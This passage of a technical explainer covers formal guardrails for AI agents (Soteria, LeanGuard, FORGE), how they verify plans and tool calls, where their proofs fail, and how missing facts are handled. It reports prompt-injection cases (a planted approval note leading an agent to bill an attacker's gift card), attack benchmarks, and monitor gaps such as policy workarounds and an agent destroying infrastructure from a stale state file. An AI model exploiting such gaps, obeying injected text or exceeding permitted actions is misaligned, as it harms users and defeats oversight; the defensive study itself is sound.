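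To keep the number of states finite, CaMeLoT leaves rules that depend on concrete values to CaMeL's checks at run time. It also simplifies loops by allowing the model to continue or exit after any iteration. Suppose a plan loops over the services billing and mailer, queries each to find out what it calls, and then deletes report-v1. The real program always queries both, but the simplified one includes a path that leaves the loop after billing. A rule that requires both queries would fail on that path, so the checker would block a good plan. The simplification hides no violations, because every real path is still in the model.

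### How Soteria verifies a plan

Soteria keeps the concrete values, so it can check rules that depend on what a tool returns. He et al. call their plan graph a guarded transition system. Each edge performs at most one action, such as a tool call, and has a condition, called a guard, that refers to the values collected so far. Every path ends in either an accepting state, where the task is complete, or a halting state, where the plan stops because it cannot safely continue.

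The checker starts at the beginning of the graph and computes a formula Σ(s) for each state s, called the symbolic state. It describes all the values the plan's variables could have at that point. If an edge leaves s with guard g and calls a tool with postcondition Q, then after the call the checker knows:

Σ(s) ∧ g ∧ Q

Where several paths meet, the checker joins their formulas with "or". In the airline plan, the only path to the cancellation goes through the guard "hours since booking ≤ 24", so the formula at that point includes this condition and the postconditions of the earlier calls. The formula can also record that the archive is in Dublin or Frankfurt, which a table of single facts cannot do, and that is enough for R4.

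Soteria uses the symbolic state for three checks.

**Preconditions.** For every tool call with precondition P, the checker must prove

Σ(s) ∧ g → P

so that no path can reach the call with invalid arguments.

**Progress.** Each non-terminal state must be reachable, which means that at least one set of values satisfies Σ(s). Whenever a state has guarded exits g₁ to gₙ, at least one must be open:

Σ(s) → g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

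The guards "24 hours or less" and "more than 24 hours" pass this check. If the second were "more than 25 hours", a booking made 24 and a half hours ago would satisfy neither guard, and the plan could not continue.

To check policy compliance, the checker needs a record of calls that have not happened yet, because the rules in He and colleagues' tests are formulas about the whole trace, like R2. It builds this record as it goes through the graph, giving each call a step number and logging its arguments and result as symbols. "Before" then means a smaller step number, and "there is a call" means the log has an entry for it. The log must satisfy every rule at every accepting and halting state.

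The airline plan fails this last check. It goes straight from checking the booking time to cancelling, so at the accepting state the log contains a cancellation but not the required call about flown flights. Soteria rejects the plan before the agent looks anything up.

Some rules, such as R4, also concern where a value comes from. The checker handles these with a provenance map, which lists the tools whose results contributed to each variable's current value. When the plan assigns a new value, the new sources replace the old ones. The map records which tool a value came from, but not which call to that tool. He and colleagues illustrate this limitation with a rule that a refund must be computed from the reservation it refunds. If a plan looks up two reservations and refunds the first with an amount taken from the second, the map lists a reservation lookup as a source of the amount, and the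 log contains a lookup of the first reservation. The plan therefore seems to satisfy the encoded rule, although the amount is wrong.

Soteria writes all these conditions as assertions in Dafny, a programming language with an automated verifier, and allows ten seconds for each state. If a check fails, the planning model receives an error message that identifies the problem and tries again, up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria runs the one that passed the most and warns the executing model about the rules it could not prove. In this guided mode, the executing model may depart from the plan, and a monitor checks each call. In strict mode, only fully verified plans run, and the system blocks every call that the plan does not allow at that point.

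### Retiring report-v1 with two more questions

The company's agent can use a branch to deal with billing and mailer. Suppose that the company has a tool, list_calls, that returns the names of the services a given service calls. The agent revises its plan:

1. Export report-v1's data to an archive.
2. Test the exported copy, and halt if the test fails.
3. Switch traffic to report-v2.
4. Call list_calls for billing.
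5. Call list_calls for mailer.
6. If report-v1 is in either list, halt. Otherwise, delete report-v1.
7. Read the service list back.

R3 refers to the state of the environment, while Soteria's policy rules refer to calls and their results. So someone has to restate R3 in terms of evidence. For the services that report their calls, the company's records can supply it. For the silent ones, let N be the list of services that do not report, here billing and mailer:

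∀i ∀x ∀y [ do(i, delete(x)) ∧ y ∈ N → ∃j ( j < i ∧ do(j, list_calls(y)) ∧ x ∉ result(j) ) ]

Before deleting x, the agent must ask every silent service what it calls and receive from each a list that does not contain x. Like R2, the new rule requires something to exist, so a missing answer stops the plan.

When the checker examines the revised plan, it does not know what billing and mailer will return. It calls the two results B and M and treats them as arbitrary lists of service names, because that is all the contract promises. On the path to the deletion, the symbolic state includes:

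source(copy) = report-v1 ∧ test = ok ∧ report-v1 ∉ B ∧ report-v1 ∉ M

The first two parts meet R2's requirements, and the last two satisfy the new rule. On the other paths the agent deletes nothing, so it can't break either rule. The proof covers every pair of lists that the tool could return, so nobody has to guess which pair is likely. The plan deletes report-v1 in one of the four possible combinations of connections and halts in the other three. This satisfies R3 in all four, provided the lists are accurate and nothing changes before the deletion.

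The progress check also helps here. Suppose list_calls can also return "unavailable", and the agent has written one branch for lists that contain report-v1 and another for lists that do not. Neither guard covers "unavailable", so the check fails and the agent has to add a branch. But if the contract does not mention "unavailable", the checker cannot detect the missing branch.

A verified plan may still fail to retire report-v1. If mailer turns out to call report-v1, the plan halts after the traffic has moved, and report-v1 keeps running. The agent could avoid this by querying the two services at the start, but the answers would then be older when it deletes report-v1. It can also query them twice, at the start to avoid wasted work and again just before the deletion.

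### What verification added in the tests

He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models. Fifty tasks were about airline reservations, 114 were about retail orders, and 43 came from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks with files, documents and a terminal. The rule sets contained 24, 33 and 41 formulas. A model drafted the formulas, and the researchers went through each policy clause by clause, which took a few hours per benchmark.

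They compared Soteria with the same models without a guardrail and with three kinds of protection: a language model that judges each call (NeMo Guardrails), the AgentSpec rules described earlier, and a monitor called Agent Behavioral Contracts. The table gives the safe success rate, which is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly without breaking a rule. The first number in each cell is for Soteria and the second is for the best of the four alternatives.

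| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.0% / 50.0% | 35.1% / 20.2% | 11.6% / 2.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.0% / 36.0% | 45.6% / 38.6% | 16.3% / 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% / 30.0% | 56.1% / 31.6% | 9.3% / 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% / 56.0% | 90.4% / 46.5% | 18.6% / 11.6% |

Soteria had no violations in any cell, while none of the alternatives exceeded 93% conformance. But a monitor should score well on conformance when it enforces the same formulas the test uses to count violations. The differences in success are more informative, though most come from one attempt at each task. When He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4 mini and only three planning retries, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

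The Toolathlon results only partly support the conclusion by He and colleagues that safety and utility need not be traded off. With Soteria, more of the tasks Opus completed were safe, but it completed 18.6% of the tasks, compared with 30.2% without a guardrail if rule violations are ignored.

To find out which part of Soteria was responsible, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

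| Configuration | GPT-5.4 mini: violations, safe success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations, safe success |
|---|---|---|
| Flat plan, not verified | 13, 44% | 27, 32% |
| With verification | 10, 46% | 24, 32% |
| With sub-plans too | 12, 50% | 22, 38% |
| With the runtime monitor too | 0, 60% | 0, 62% |

Verification alone removed only three violations for each model, and the monitor removed the rest. Gemini's task completion rate stayed at 62% with the monitor, but the tasks it had completed by breaking a rule were now completed without breaking one.

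A violation can still occur after verification if the proof was incomplete or the executing model did not follow the plan. For GPT-5.4 mini, 12 violations remained in the configuration without the monitor. Incomplete proofs probably explain few of them, because in a separate comparison Soteria, with sub-plans, fully verified 65 of the 68 plans this model produced. More likely, the model deviated from the plan. A proof about a plan does not cover calls outside it, so a "pass" before execution provides little protection without a monitor or a strict mode.

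Plans also helped in ways that had little to do with proof. GPT-5.4 mini committed 29 violations with no plan and 13 with an unverified one, a larger drop than verification achieved. Gemini's count, however, rose from 25 to 27. On the retail tasks, Opus without a guardrail often collected all the information it needed and then handed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that required one. A plan that named the change and its arguments corrected this, which probably explains much of the rise from 46.5% to 90.4%.

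The sub-plans are standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding a reservation, that Soteria verifies once and reuses. The larger plan calls a sub-plan as if it were a tool and relies only on its contract. This reduced the median plan size from 11 states to 8. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share that passed on the first attempt was 48.5% with sub-plans and 23.3% without. Plans without sub-plans tended to fail because they broke a rule and needed a redesign, while those with sub-plans mostly failed because of syntax errors that a retry could fix.

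For report-v1, one sub-plan could export and test a backup, and another could delete a service. The checker does not look inside sub-plans when it verifies the larger plan, so their contracts have to express R2. The backup procedure's contract must guarantee a tested copy of the named service, and the deletion procedure's contract must require one. If a contract specifies only "a tested copy", it has the same flaw as the draft of R2, which did not link the backup to the component.

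Planning can raise costs, especially in conversations, because Soteria makes a new plan each time the user replies. An airline task with Opus cost about $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, the cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43, since the agent wasted fewer steps.

### What the proof takes for granted

He and colleagues corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. This is a sensible way to improve a rule set, but it means they refined the final rules using agents' behavior on the test tasks. A company that has just written R1 to R4 has no such behavior to learn from when its first plan arrives.

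Some gaps remain in the published formulas. The airline's policy awards $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount for either event, so an agent could pay a delayed passenger twice the correct sum without a violation. In another case, an agent without a guardrail upgraded a reservation to business class because business tickets can be cancelled, a workaround that the policy does not permit. The published rules would stop that agent because it did not check whether a flight had been flown. They appear to allow the same workaround if the agent makes that check, pays by card, and looks up the reservation again after the upgrade.

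The prover, Dafny, relies on solvers that handle only part of first-order logic well, and a proof may not finish in the time allowed. Soteria also rejects any plan whose graph contains a cycle, so an agent cannot use an open-ended loop to repeat a request to mailer until it responds. The agent can, however, write out three attempts as three branches.

The largest assumption is that the tool contracts are true. The proof about report-v1 covers every list that list_calls might return, but it assumes that the list contains every service that mailer calls. The tool might read mailer's configuration file and miss a monthly job that somebody set up in a separate scheduler. Soteria's test of postconditions would not detect this, because an incomplete list of service names still has the right form. N could also be incomplete, if the company has a ninth service that nobody put in the inventory. R3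 applies to the state just before the deletion, but the answers come from steps 4 and 5. If somebody deploys a new version of mailer in between, the agent can follow the verified plan exactly and still delete a service that mailer has begun to use.

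## Establishing the facts that the rules refer to

Soteria's proof about report-v1 is only as reliable as the lists that list_calls returns. Similarly, even a correctly written R2 can give the wrong verdict if the log is wrong. Suppose the export tool reads from a test database also named report-v1. The log then describes the copy as a backup of report-v1, the agent's test of it succeeds, and R2 allows the deletion of data that nobody has saved. R2 can also block a good plan, for example if the test succeeds but the log shows a timeout.

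### What counts as evidence

The agent's own statements are poor evidence because the checker exists to test them. If the checker accepts "I have verified the backup" as proof, the agent can satisfy R2 by writing that sentence without running the test.

Text inside tool outputs is also unreliable, since other people may have written it. Sankar and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to exchange an item in an online shop. An attacker has planted a note in a tool output, falsely claiming that the customer has already approved the exchange. The unguarded agent bills the price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. LeanGuard denies the same call because its own records contain no confirmation and the card is not on the customer's account.

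R2 still has to rely on the result of a tool, the backup test, and how far that result can be trusted depends on who could have written it. If only the backup tool can set the status field, and the host program records it as soon as the call returns, the agent has no chance to alter it. But anyone who can edit the service list could have written a free-text description in it, such as "retired, safe to delete".

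A rule writer can ask four questions about every fact in a formula:

1. Who wrote it? R1 depends on W, the list of permitted writers. If W is a file in a repository that the agent can change, the agent can add any component to it.
2. When did they write it? One of LeanGuard's policies accepts a confirmation for a sensitive action only if it is less than ten minutes old.
3. Can it change before the agent acts on it? A backup's origin can't, but mailer's connections can, which is mainly a problem for the monitor.
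4. What does the checker do if the fact is missing or malformed?

The first question separates trusted evidence, which comes from an authoritative source that the agent cannot write to, from everything else. The fourth is easy to overlook because a checker that handles it badly still works correctly as long as the data is complete.

### How LeanGuard decides

When the agent proposes a call, the host program intercepts it and passes it to a domain adapter, which is trusted code written for that shop or airline. The adapter takes a snapshot of the backend, validates the call's arguments and derives the facts the policy needs. The snapshot's revision number is a digest of the data that permission depends on, so it changes whenever that data does. LeanGuard also keeps the facts it recorded for earlier calls, and later tool output cannot replace them.

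The policy has three kinds of rules. A permit places an action in an authorized class, and LeanGuard denies any action without one. A requirement adds a condition that must also hold, such as the customer's confirmation. A forbid blocks the action whatever the other rules allow. Let c be the context of the decision, made up of the proposed call, the evidence from the adapter and the history so far. With P, R and F as the permits, requirements and forbids that apply to c, Sankar and colleagues define the decision D as follows:

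D(c) = allow ⟺ (∃p ∈ P: p(c)) ∧ (∀r ∈ R: r(c)) ∧ (∀f ∈ F: ¬f(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c)

At least one permit and every requirement must hold, no forbid may hold, and every relevant part of the policy must evaluate without an error. LeanGuard treats missing data as an error rather than as a false condition.

The difference matters for R3, which requires that no call exist. If mailer's list is missing, a checker without the error condition could treat the gap as "no call" and allow the deletion. The error condition stops the deletion, but only if the adapter expects a list from mailer. If a service is missing from the inventory, no lookup fails, so no error occurs and the formula can still return "allow".

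A call whose outcome is unknown creates a different gap in the evidence. If a refund call times out, the money may or may not have gone out, and an agent that tries again may pay twice. LeanGuard therefore records a dispatch reservation before it runs a tool and adds the outcome (success, failure or unknown) afterwards. A single-use operation becomes unavailable as soon as the reservation exists. If the outcome stays unknown, the reservation remains in place, any quota the call used stays used, and the system does not retry automatically.

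LeanGuard treats a person's confirmation as evidence too, and binds it to one action. The host shows the user a proposal that states the exact action, arguments and resource, and ties it to the current revision of the data. The confirmation counts only if it matches all of these and nobody has revoked or already used it. An engineer who approves deleting report-v1 has therefore not approved deleting report-v2, or a second attempt after the data has changed.

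Sankar and colleagues prove that for every policy and every context, if LeanGuard returns "allow", the context satisfies the policy's definition in temporal logic. Lean checks the proof once, when the policy is built, so individual calls need no new proofs. The guarantee applies to the real environment only if observation is faithful and every consequential call passes through the monitor. An operator can do a lot to keep calls inside the monitor by giving the tools' passwords and keys only to the host program. Observation must be faithful for each adapter and each fact, including consent. The theorem guarantees that a matching, unused confirmation exists, but the proof does not cover how a free-form conversation becomes a confirmation record.

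### What happened in the tests

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models, ranging from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They used τ²-bench, where agents serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company, and DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. A direct attack puts the harmful instruction in the request itself, and an indirect one hides it in material that the agent reads. In one configuration, the agent was told only that a denied call had not run. In another, the feedback also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

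| | No guard | LeanGuard, bare denial | LeanGuard with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench: tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| τ²-bench: episodes flagged by a judge model | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| DTap: harmless tasks completed | 53.1% | not tested | 12.5% |
| DTap: direct attacks that succeeded | 57.9% | not tested | 5.9% |
| DTap: indirect attacks that succeeded | 22.3% | not tested | 3.8% |

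On τ²-bench, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that broke the formal policy and changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. This is a minimum because a replay cannot check consent. LeanGuard let no such call through, but this follows from its design, as does Soteria's perfect conformance. The drop in completed tasks was statistically significant when LeanGuard only denied calls, but not when it also gave feedback. Even with feedback, success on the shop's tasks fell by 7.9 percentage points, while the other two domains gained slightly. Part of the reason may be a rule on how often an agent may modify an order, which is stricter than the shop's own policy and applied to 158 of the stopped calls.

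After reading the conversations, the judge model flagged 88 episodes in which LeanGuard had allowed every call and given feedback. An audit found that the two often had different evidence. In 18 cases the judge flagged an agent for switching on roaming, while LeanGuard had a record that the phone was abroad. In a smaller group the error was on LeanGuard's side, because the separate model call that stood in for the confirmation screen had produced a wrong record, such as an approval that left out the customer's payment limit. LeanGuard applied its rule correctly to that record and allowed the call. Bad data also caused LeanGuard to block 72 calls wrongly, because the adapter mishandled the precision of prices.

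Most of the fall from 53.1% to 12.5% on DTap comes from the test setup rather than from strict checking, because the researchers gave the agents permission to read but not to write. Of the 1,918 harmless tasks that agents solved only without the guard, 992 were medical tasks in which LeanGuard had refused to register the patient, and 810 needed some other unauthorized write. Only 103 failed first because of a missing or unclear fact. In the phone company's tasks, which rarely need a write, success stayed at about 75% while successful direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The attack figures also partly reflect the restricted permissions. LeanGuard stopped every attack in the finance tasks, but those agents were easy to protect because they weren't allowed to trade at all.

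LeanGuard could not determine the effects of some calls. These made up 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks outside the medical domain. Across all DTap episodes, it could not determine the effects of 5,792 calls, almost half of which were general shell commands. As with Terraform's "destroy", the checker cannot apply R2 or R3 to such a command without information about what the command will delete. LeanGuard stops any call whose effects it cannot model, which prevents false passes but makes it poorly suited to agents that work mostly in a terminal.

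None of the 289 attacks that succeeded despite LeanGuard involved a permitted call that changed anything. The harm was in the text of the answer, such as a wrong bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis, which a checker of tool calls cannot control.

Feedback helped agents recover from denials, though not often. Blocked calls on τ²-bench fell from 983 to 719, and the share of denied actions that an agent later carried out properly, after meeting the missing requirement, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Four of the five models completed more tasks with feedback than with bare denials, but the overall gain of two points could be due to chance. The largest model did worse with feedback, probably for unrelated reasons, since in 35 of the 43 tasks that it solved only with bare denials, it never received a denial in the run with feedback.

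LeanGuard can also search for a repair, a small edit to the call's arguments, and prove that the policy allows the edited call. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on recorded denials, so no agent received a repair. Of the 1,613 policy denials, 252 were due to argument values, and the search found a proven repair for 88 of those, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 cases, the repair changed the refund's destination to the original payment method.

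Resolving most of the other denials required something that no edit can supply, such as a customer's approval or an earlier step. This limits what repair could do for report-v1. If R3 fails because mailer's list is missing, changing the delete call's arguments won't produce the list.

### FORGE and its contract with the environment

The assumption of faithful observation is short but broad. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) states a similar assumption more exactly. Its system, FORGE, checks the actions of one or more agents against rules in Datalog. The rules refer to facts such as "this action is a call to that tool", "this event depends on that one" and "this person manages that one". FORGE gets these facts from an observability service, which records messages, calls and results as they happen, and from outside functions,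 which look up the rest, for instance in a staff directory or a record of approvals.

The environment contract concerns the relevant facts, meaning those whose truth or falsity decides the verdict. It has two parts:

- Soundness: every relevant fact that the environment supplies is true.
- Sufficiency: the environment supplies every relevant fact that is true.

If both hold, the monitor may treat any relevant fact it does not receive as false. Let E be the set of supplied facts, E* the set of facts that are actually true, and v the proposed action. The theorem then says:

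authorize(E, v) = authorize(E*, v)

The two sets agree on every fact that affects the verdict, so they produce the same verdict. Therefore, no action runs if the policy would deny it given the true facts. Nearly all the difficulty is in meeting the contract.

In the company's case, the contract's sufficiency condition fails for R3. If mailer calls report-v1 and does not report the call, the environment has failed to supply a relevant fact. The theorem no longer applies, but the monitor still treats the missing fact as false and returns "allow". The contract has no mechanism for alerting the monitor to the omission.

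The contract also lets whoever sets up the system define what each fact means. "This message is confidential" can mean that the message is actually confidential, or only that a certain classifier labels it confidential. The company could likewise define calls(y, x) as "y's latest report lists x". The records would then meet the contract, because billing and mailer have no reports and therefore no reported calls. R3 would be easy to enforce, but it would only forbid deleting a service that appears in another service's latest report. An operator told that a system meets its contract should therefore ask how it defines each fact.

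FORGE is more reliable for facts about events inside the system. It replaces the function that sends out tool calls with a wrapper, gives each message an identifier when it is created, and records which earlier messages went into it. The agent supplies none of these links. One policy that Palumbo and colleagues wrote for a coding agent prevents it from publishing code until two security scans have covered every recent edit. The company could apply the same requirement to R2, so that the backup test must come after the export and cover the copy that the export produced. However, FORGE records only what passes through its wrappers, so if the agent's code opens a network connection directly, that connection will be missing from the record.

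More detailed facts can also reduce false blocks. Palumbo and colleagues compared two policies on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool outputs contain hidden instructions. The first policy, taken from the earlier system FIDES, blocks every consequential call once the agent has read untrusted content. The second traces where each action's target came from and checks whether the user asked for that action. The agent also used a defence built into the benchmark, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool outputs.

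| | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence only | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| With the FIDES policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| With the policy on origins | 0.9% | 62.5% |

When origins were traced, agents completed nearly twice as many tasks as under the FIDES policy, with almost the same protection. Their completion rate was still about 21 percentage points lower than with the built-in defence alone.

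### Values that do not exist yet

The calls that LeanGuard stopped on DTap included 835 orders to trade shares at the market price. These orders have no price until they execute, so no database could have supplied it. Infrastructure plans often have the same problem. A Terraform plan shows "(known after apply)" next to every value that will exist only after the change is made.

Suppose that the company's archive does not exist yet, and the agent plans to create it with Terraform and let the hosting provider choose the region. R4 requires a location in the EU, but the plan does not contain one. A program that reads the plan might find this (the names are invented):

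```
"after":         { "name": "report-archive" }
"after_unknown": { "region": true }
```

According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the "after" field describes the object as it will be after the change, leaving out values that are still unknown. The "after_unknown" field marks each of those values with "true". The plan also contains a simpler summary, "planned_values", which leaves unknown values out or sets them to null, so a program that reads only the summary can't distinguish an unknown value from one that nobody set.

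A policy test for R4 can deal with the missing region in at least three ways:

| Test | Frankfurt | Virginia | Known after apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a violation if a region outside the EU appears in "after" | pass | violation | **pass** |
| Report a violation unless an EU region appears in "after" | pass | violation | violation |
| Look in "after_unknown" first, then in "after" | pass | violation | unknown |

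The first test lets the archive through wherever the provider puts it. The second is safe, but it reports to the agent that the plan breaks R4 before anyone knows whether it does. Only the third describes the situation correctly. *Import*, a page in HashiCorp's documentation for its policy language Sentinel, recommends a check of this kind. It explains that when a field is missing from "after", generally either its value is unknown or that type of object has no such field, and "after_unknown" can show which. The page's sample rule accepts a new server only if its machine image is already known.

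Even the third test can go wrong with nested values. In *JSON plan output data missing?*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a Terraform user describes a disk whose settings were all unknown, including whether it was encrypted. The machine-readable plan had a single "true" for the whole disk instead of an entry for each setting. A test that looks for an "encrypted" entry under "after_unknown" would find nothing and might treat the value as known, so it has to check the enclosing levels too.

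Terraform's own checks distinguish these cases. HashiCorp lists four possible results: "pass", "fail" (the condition is false), "error" (the condition itself is invalid) and "unknown" (the condition can't be evaluated until the plan has run). For R4, an "unknown" means that the company has to check again after the agent creates the empty archive. The checker then queries the provider for the archive's location, and the agent may export customer data only if this second check passes. If the archive turns out to be in Virginia, the company has lost only an empty archive.

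A plan can also leave out whole objects. Terraform lets users limit a run to chosen targets, and HashiCorp warns that the list of changes then includes only those targets. A policy check that searches the list for any other object will not find it. An operator can guard against this by rejecting every targeted run.

Terraform's record of the existing infrastructure needs care for a different reason, which is that the agent may be using the wrong state file. HashiCorp describes this state as always fully known, meaning that no recorded value is waiting for a future step. An old state file led the agent to destroy Grigorev's platform, even though that file could have been complete in this sense.

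### The facts behind R1 to R4

The table below applies the questions about evidence to the revised plan for report-v1, assuming that the archive is new. Where a fact could come from either the agent or another source, the table gives the other source. For R1, the checker uses login credentials to identify the component that writes to the archive, because the agent could put any name in the call's arguments.

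| Rule | Fact | Source | Age when the checker uses it | If missing or malformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Permitted writers | Access list that only the operator can change | Read at each write | Stop the write |
| R1 | Component doing the writing | Credentials used for the call | Current | Stop the write |
| R2 | The copy came from report-v1 | Export tool's record of the database it read | Fixed at step 1 | No deletion |
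| R2 | The test of the copy succeeded | Backup tool's result, logged by the host | Fixed at step 2, but report-v1 may have stored new data since the export | No deletion |
| R3 | Calls made by the four reporting services | Their own reports | Up to a day | Treat as unknown, ask the service |
| R3 | Calls made by billing and mailer | list_calls | Since steps 4 and 5 | Halt before the deletion |
| R3 | Which services exist | Company inventory | Unclear | A missing list stops the plan, but a missing entry goes unnoticed |
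| R4 | Location of the archive | Hosting provider, asked directly | Does not exist until the archive does, then read before the export | No export |
| R4 | Whether the data comes from customers | Labels on report-v1's tables, set by the data's owner | As old as the last review | Treat as customer data |

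## Deciding what a missing record means

When a fact is missing, a checker may stop the plan, query another service, assume the stricter case or fail to detect the gap. Somebody has to choose the response for each fact, because most tools for building checkers treat missing facts as false by default.

### Why so much software treats missing facts as false

In 1978, Raymond Reiter gave the name "closed-world assumption" to the practice of treating anything not recorded as false. Passengers do this when they find no train at 03:10 in a railway timetable and conclude that none runs then. Likewise, the company records only the connections that exist between its software services, because a list of every unconnected pair would be long and tedious to maintain.

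In logical terms, let KB be the recorded statements and p any simple fact, such as "mailer calls report-v1". The assumption adds "not p" for every p that the records do not imply:

CWA(KB) = KB ∪ { ¬p : KB ⊭ p }

Keith Clark's negation as failure, also from 1978, turns this idea into a procedure. When a program in the logic language Prolog has to establish "not p", it tries to prove p. If every attempt fails, it treats p as false.

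Classical planners also benefit from treating every unlisted fact as false, because a list of true facts then describes exactly one state. The planner can simulate an action by adding some facts to the list and removing others, without tracking several states at once.

Readers can trust a timetable this way because the railway decides which trains run and publishes the decision. The code and settings of mailer, not the company's records, determine what it calls. When records are incomplete, a closed-world conclusion can also change even though the environment hasn't. If somebody imports mailer's connections on Tuesday, a plan that passed R3 on Monday may now fail it, although mailer has been calling report-v1 all along.

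The assumption can also produce a contradiction when a record contains an "or". Suppose the records state that the archive is in Dublin or Frankfurt. They don't imply either city on its own, so the assumption adds both "not in Dublin" and "not in Frankfurt", which together contradict the record. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, including that R4 holds and that it does not. Ordinary databases avoid this only because their tables can't record an "or".

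### One rule, four states and three plans

Without the closed-world assumption, the missing records for billing and mailer leave four possible states, and the checker can return "pass" only if the rule holds in all of them. The table below applies R3 to the original plan, to the revised plan that halts if either service calls report-v1, and to a faulty revision that halts only if both do. It assumes that list_calls returns complete lists and that nothing changes before the deletion.

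| Billing calls report-v1 | Mailer calls report-v1 | Original plan | Halts if either calls | Halts only if both call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | holds | holds | holds |
| yes | no | broken | holds | broken |
| no | yes | broken | holds | broken |
| yes | yes | broken | holds | holds |
| **Verdict** | | **unknown** | **pass** | **unknown** |

A closed-world checker evaluates only the top row, so it passes all three plans. The same two facts are missing in every column, but the revised plan gets a real "pass" because it makes its deletion conditional on them. So after an "unknown" verdict, the agent can sometimes write a plan that is safe whatever the missing facts turn out to be, and the checker can approve it before anyone finds them.

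Lobo, Mendez and Taylor define truth in the same way in *Knowledge and the Action Description Language A*. A formula is true if it holds in every state the agent considers possible, and false if it holds in none of them. One of their examples also has four states, because an agent outside a room doesn't know whether the whiteboard is clean or whether it is raining. The light is on and the curtains are open, so the agent can find out both with one look into the room.

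Before it looks, the agent doesn't know which of the four states it will find, but it knows that it will find out. Lobo and colleagues represent this with sets of sets of states. An agent that will still not know about the rain has one set containing both possibilities, while an agent that will know has two sets with one possibility each. A checker that examines the revised plan in advance needs the same distinction. It does not know what mailer calls, but it knows that the agent will have an answer by step 6.

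Looking can also fail. Another of their agents wakes up in a room without knowing whether it is facing the door. If it looks while facing the wrong way, it learns only that it is facing the wrong way, and the door may still be open or closed. Similarly, if mailer is down when the agent calls list_calls, it learns that mailer is down, but both possibilities about mailer's connections remain.

### Which rules a gap can break

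A missing record can cause a false block under R2, which requires a test to exist, and a false pass under R3, which requires that no caller exist. If every recorded fact is true and the sequence of actions is fixed, the other closed-world answer is reliable for each rule:

| Closed-world answer | R2: a test must exist | R3: no caller may exist |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | reliable | may be a false pass |
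| Violation | may be a false block | reliable |

This lets the company keep an existing closed-world tool. If the tool finds that a fixed plan breaks R3, the company can keep that verdict because a recorded caller exists. If the tool reports a pass, the company should change it to "unknown" unless somebody has established that the caller records are complete.

Searching a formula for "there is no" finds R3 but misses R4, which has the same danger. R4 requires all customer data to be in the EU. A closed-world checker blocks the plan if the archive's location is missing, but if the label marking a table as customer data is missing, the checker concludes that the rule doesn't apply, and the agent may export the table to Virginia. Anything to the left of an arrow is negated, as the label is here, because "if A then B" means "not A, or B".

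A rule writer can therefore count the negations that apply to each fact in a formula, including those implicit in implication arrows. A missing record can cause a false pass if the count is odd and a false block if it is even. A softer version of R3 allows the deletion once the owner of every caller has agreed. Under that rule, a missing caller record can let a bad plan through, and a missing agreement record can block a good one.

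The count assumes that the existing records are true. Outdated records have the opposite effect from missing ones. If the records still list a call that mailer stopped making last week, R3 blocks a good plan. If they list a successful test of a backup that somebody has since deleted, R2 passes a bad plan.

### A third truth value

Going through every state takes work, so many systems give each fact one of three values and calculate with those. The logician Stephen Kleene introduced the usual tables. The rows below are the ones that involve "unknown":

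| p | q | p and q | p or q | not p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | unknown | unknown | true | false |
| false | unknown | false | unknown | true |
| unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |

An "or" with one true part is true, and an "and" with one false part is false, even if the other part is unknown. If the records show that billing calls report-v1, the tables correctly show that the original plan breaks R3, even though mailer's connections are unknown. If neither service reports its calls, the tables correctly give "unknown".

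The tables fail when the same unknown fact appears twice. Let p be "mailer calls report-v1". The formula "p or not p" is true in every possible state, but the tables combine unknown with unknown and return unknown. This may look like a logician's curiosity, but the revised plan has exactly this form. Leaving billing aside, the plan deletes report-v1 only when p is false, so "the agent deletes" amounts to "not p". R3 forbids deleting while mailer calls:

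¬(¬p ∧ p), which is equivalent to p ∨ ¬p

A checker that relies on the tables would therefore stop a plan that the agent wrote to respect R3. Soteria's solver avoids this error because it treats mailer's answer as a single symbol throughout, and the same list cannot both contain report-v1 and not contain it. The tables do err on the safe side, since they can cause false blocks but not false passes. When they return "true", the formula is true in every possible state.

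SQL, the standard database language, marks missing values as NULL and uses these truth tables to handle them. A query for archives whose region is the EU or is not the EU leaves out every archive whose region is NULL. SQL treats an unknown result in opposite ways in queries and constraints. A query returns only rows for which its condition is true, while a CHECK constraint, which controls what may enter a table, rejects only rows for which its condition is false. If an archive has no recorded region, a query with the condition "region = 'EU'" leaves it out, but a CHECK constraint with the same condition accepts it.

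### When "unknown" is an ordinary value

Some checkers have a value called "unknown" but no third truth value. One example is *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a language model revises a guardrail's rules as feedback arrives from deployment. A smaller model turns each proposed action into a record with fixed fields, such as the data's sensitivity and the recipient's affiliation. It writes "unknown" in any field it cannot determine.

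The rules test these fields with two operators, "in" and "not_in", which always return true or false. For them "unknown" is a value like any other, and it is naturally absent from most lists. Applied to the archive's region, this gives:

| Condition | EU | US | unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| region in {EU} | true | false | false |
| region not_in {US} | true | false | **true** |
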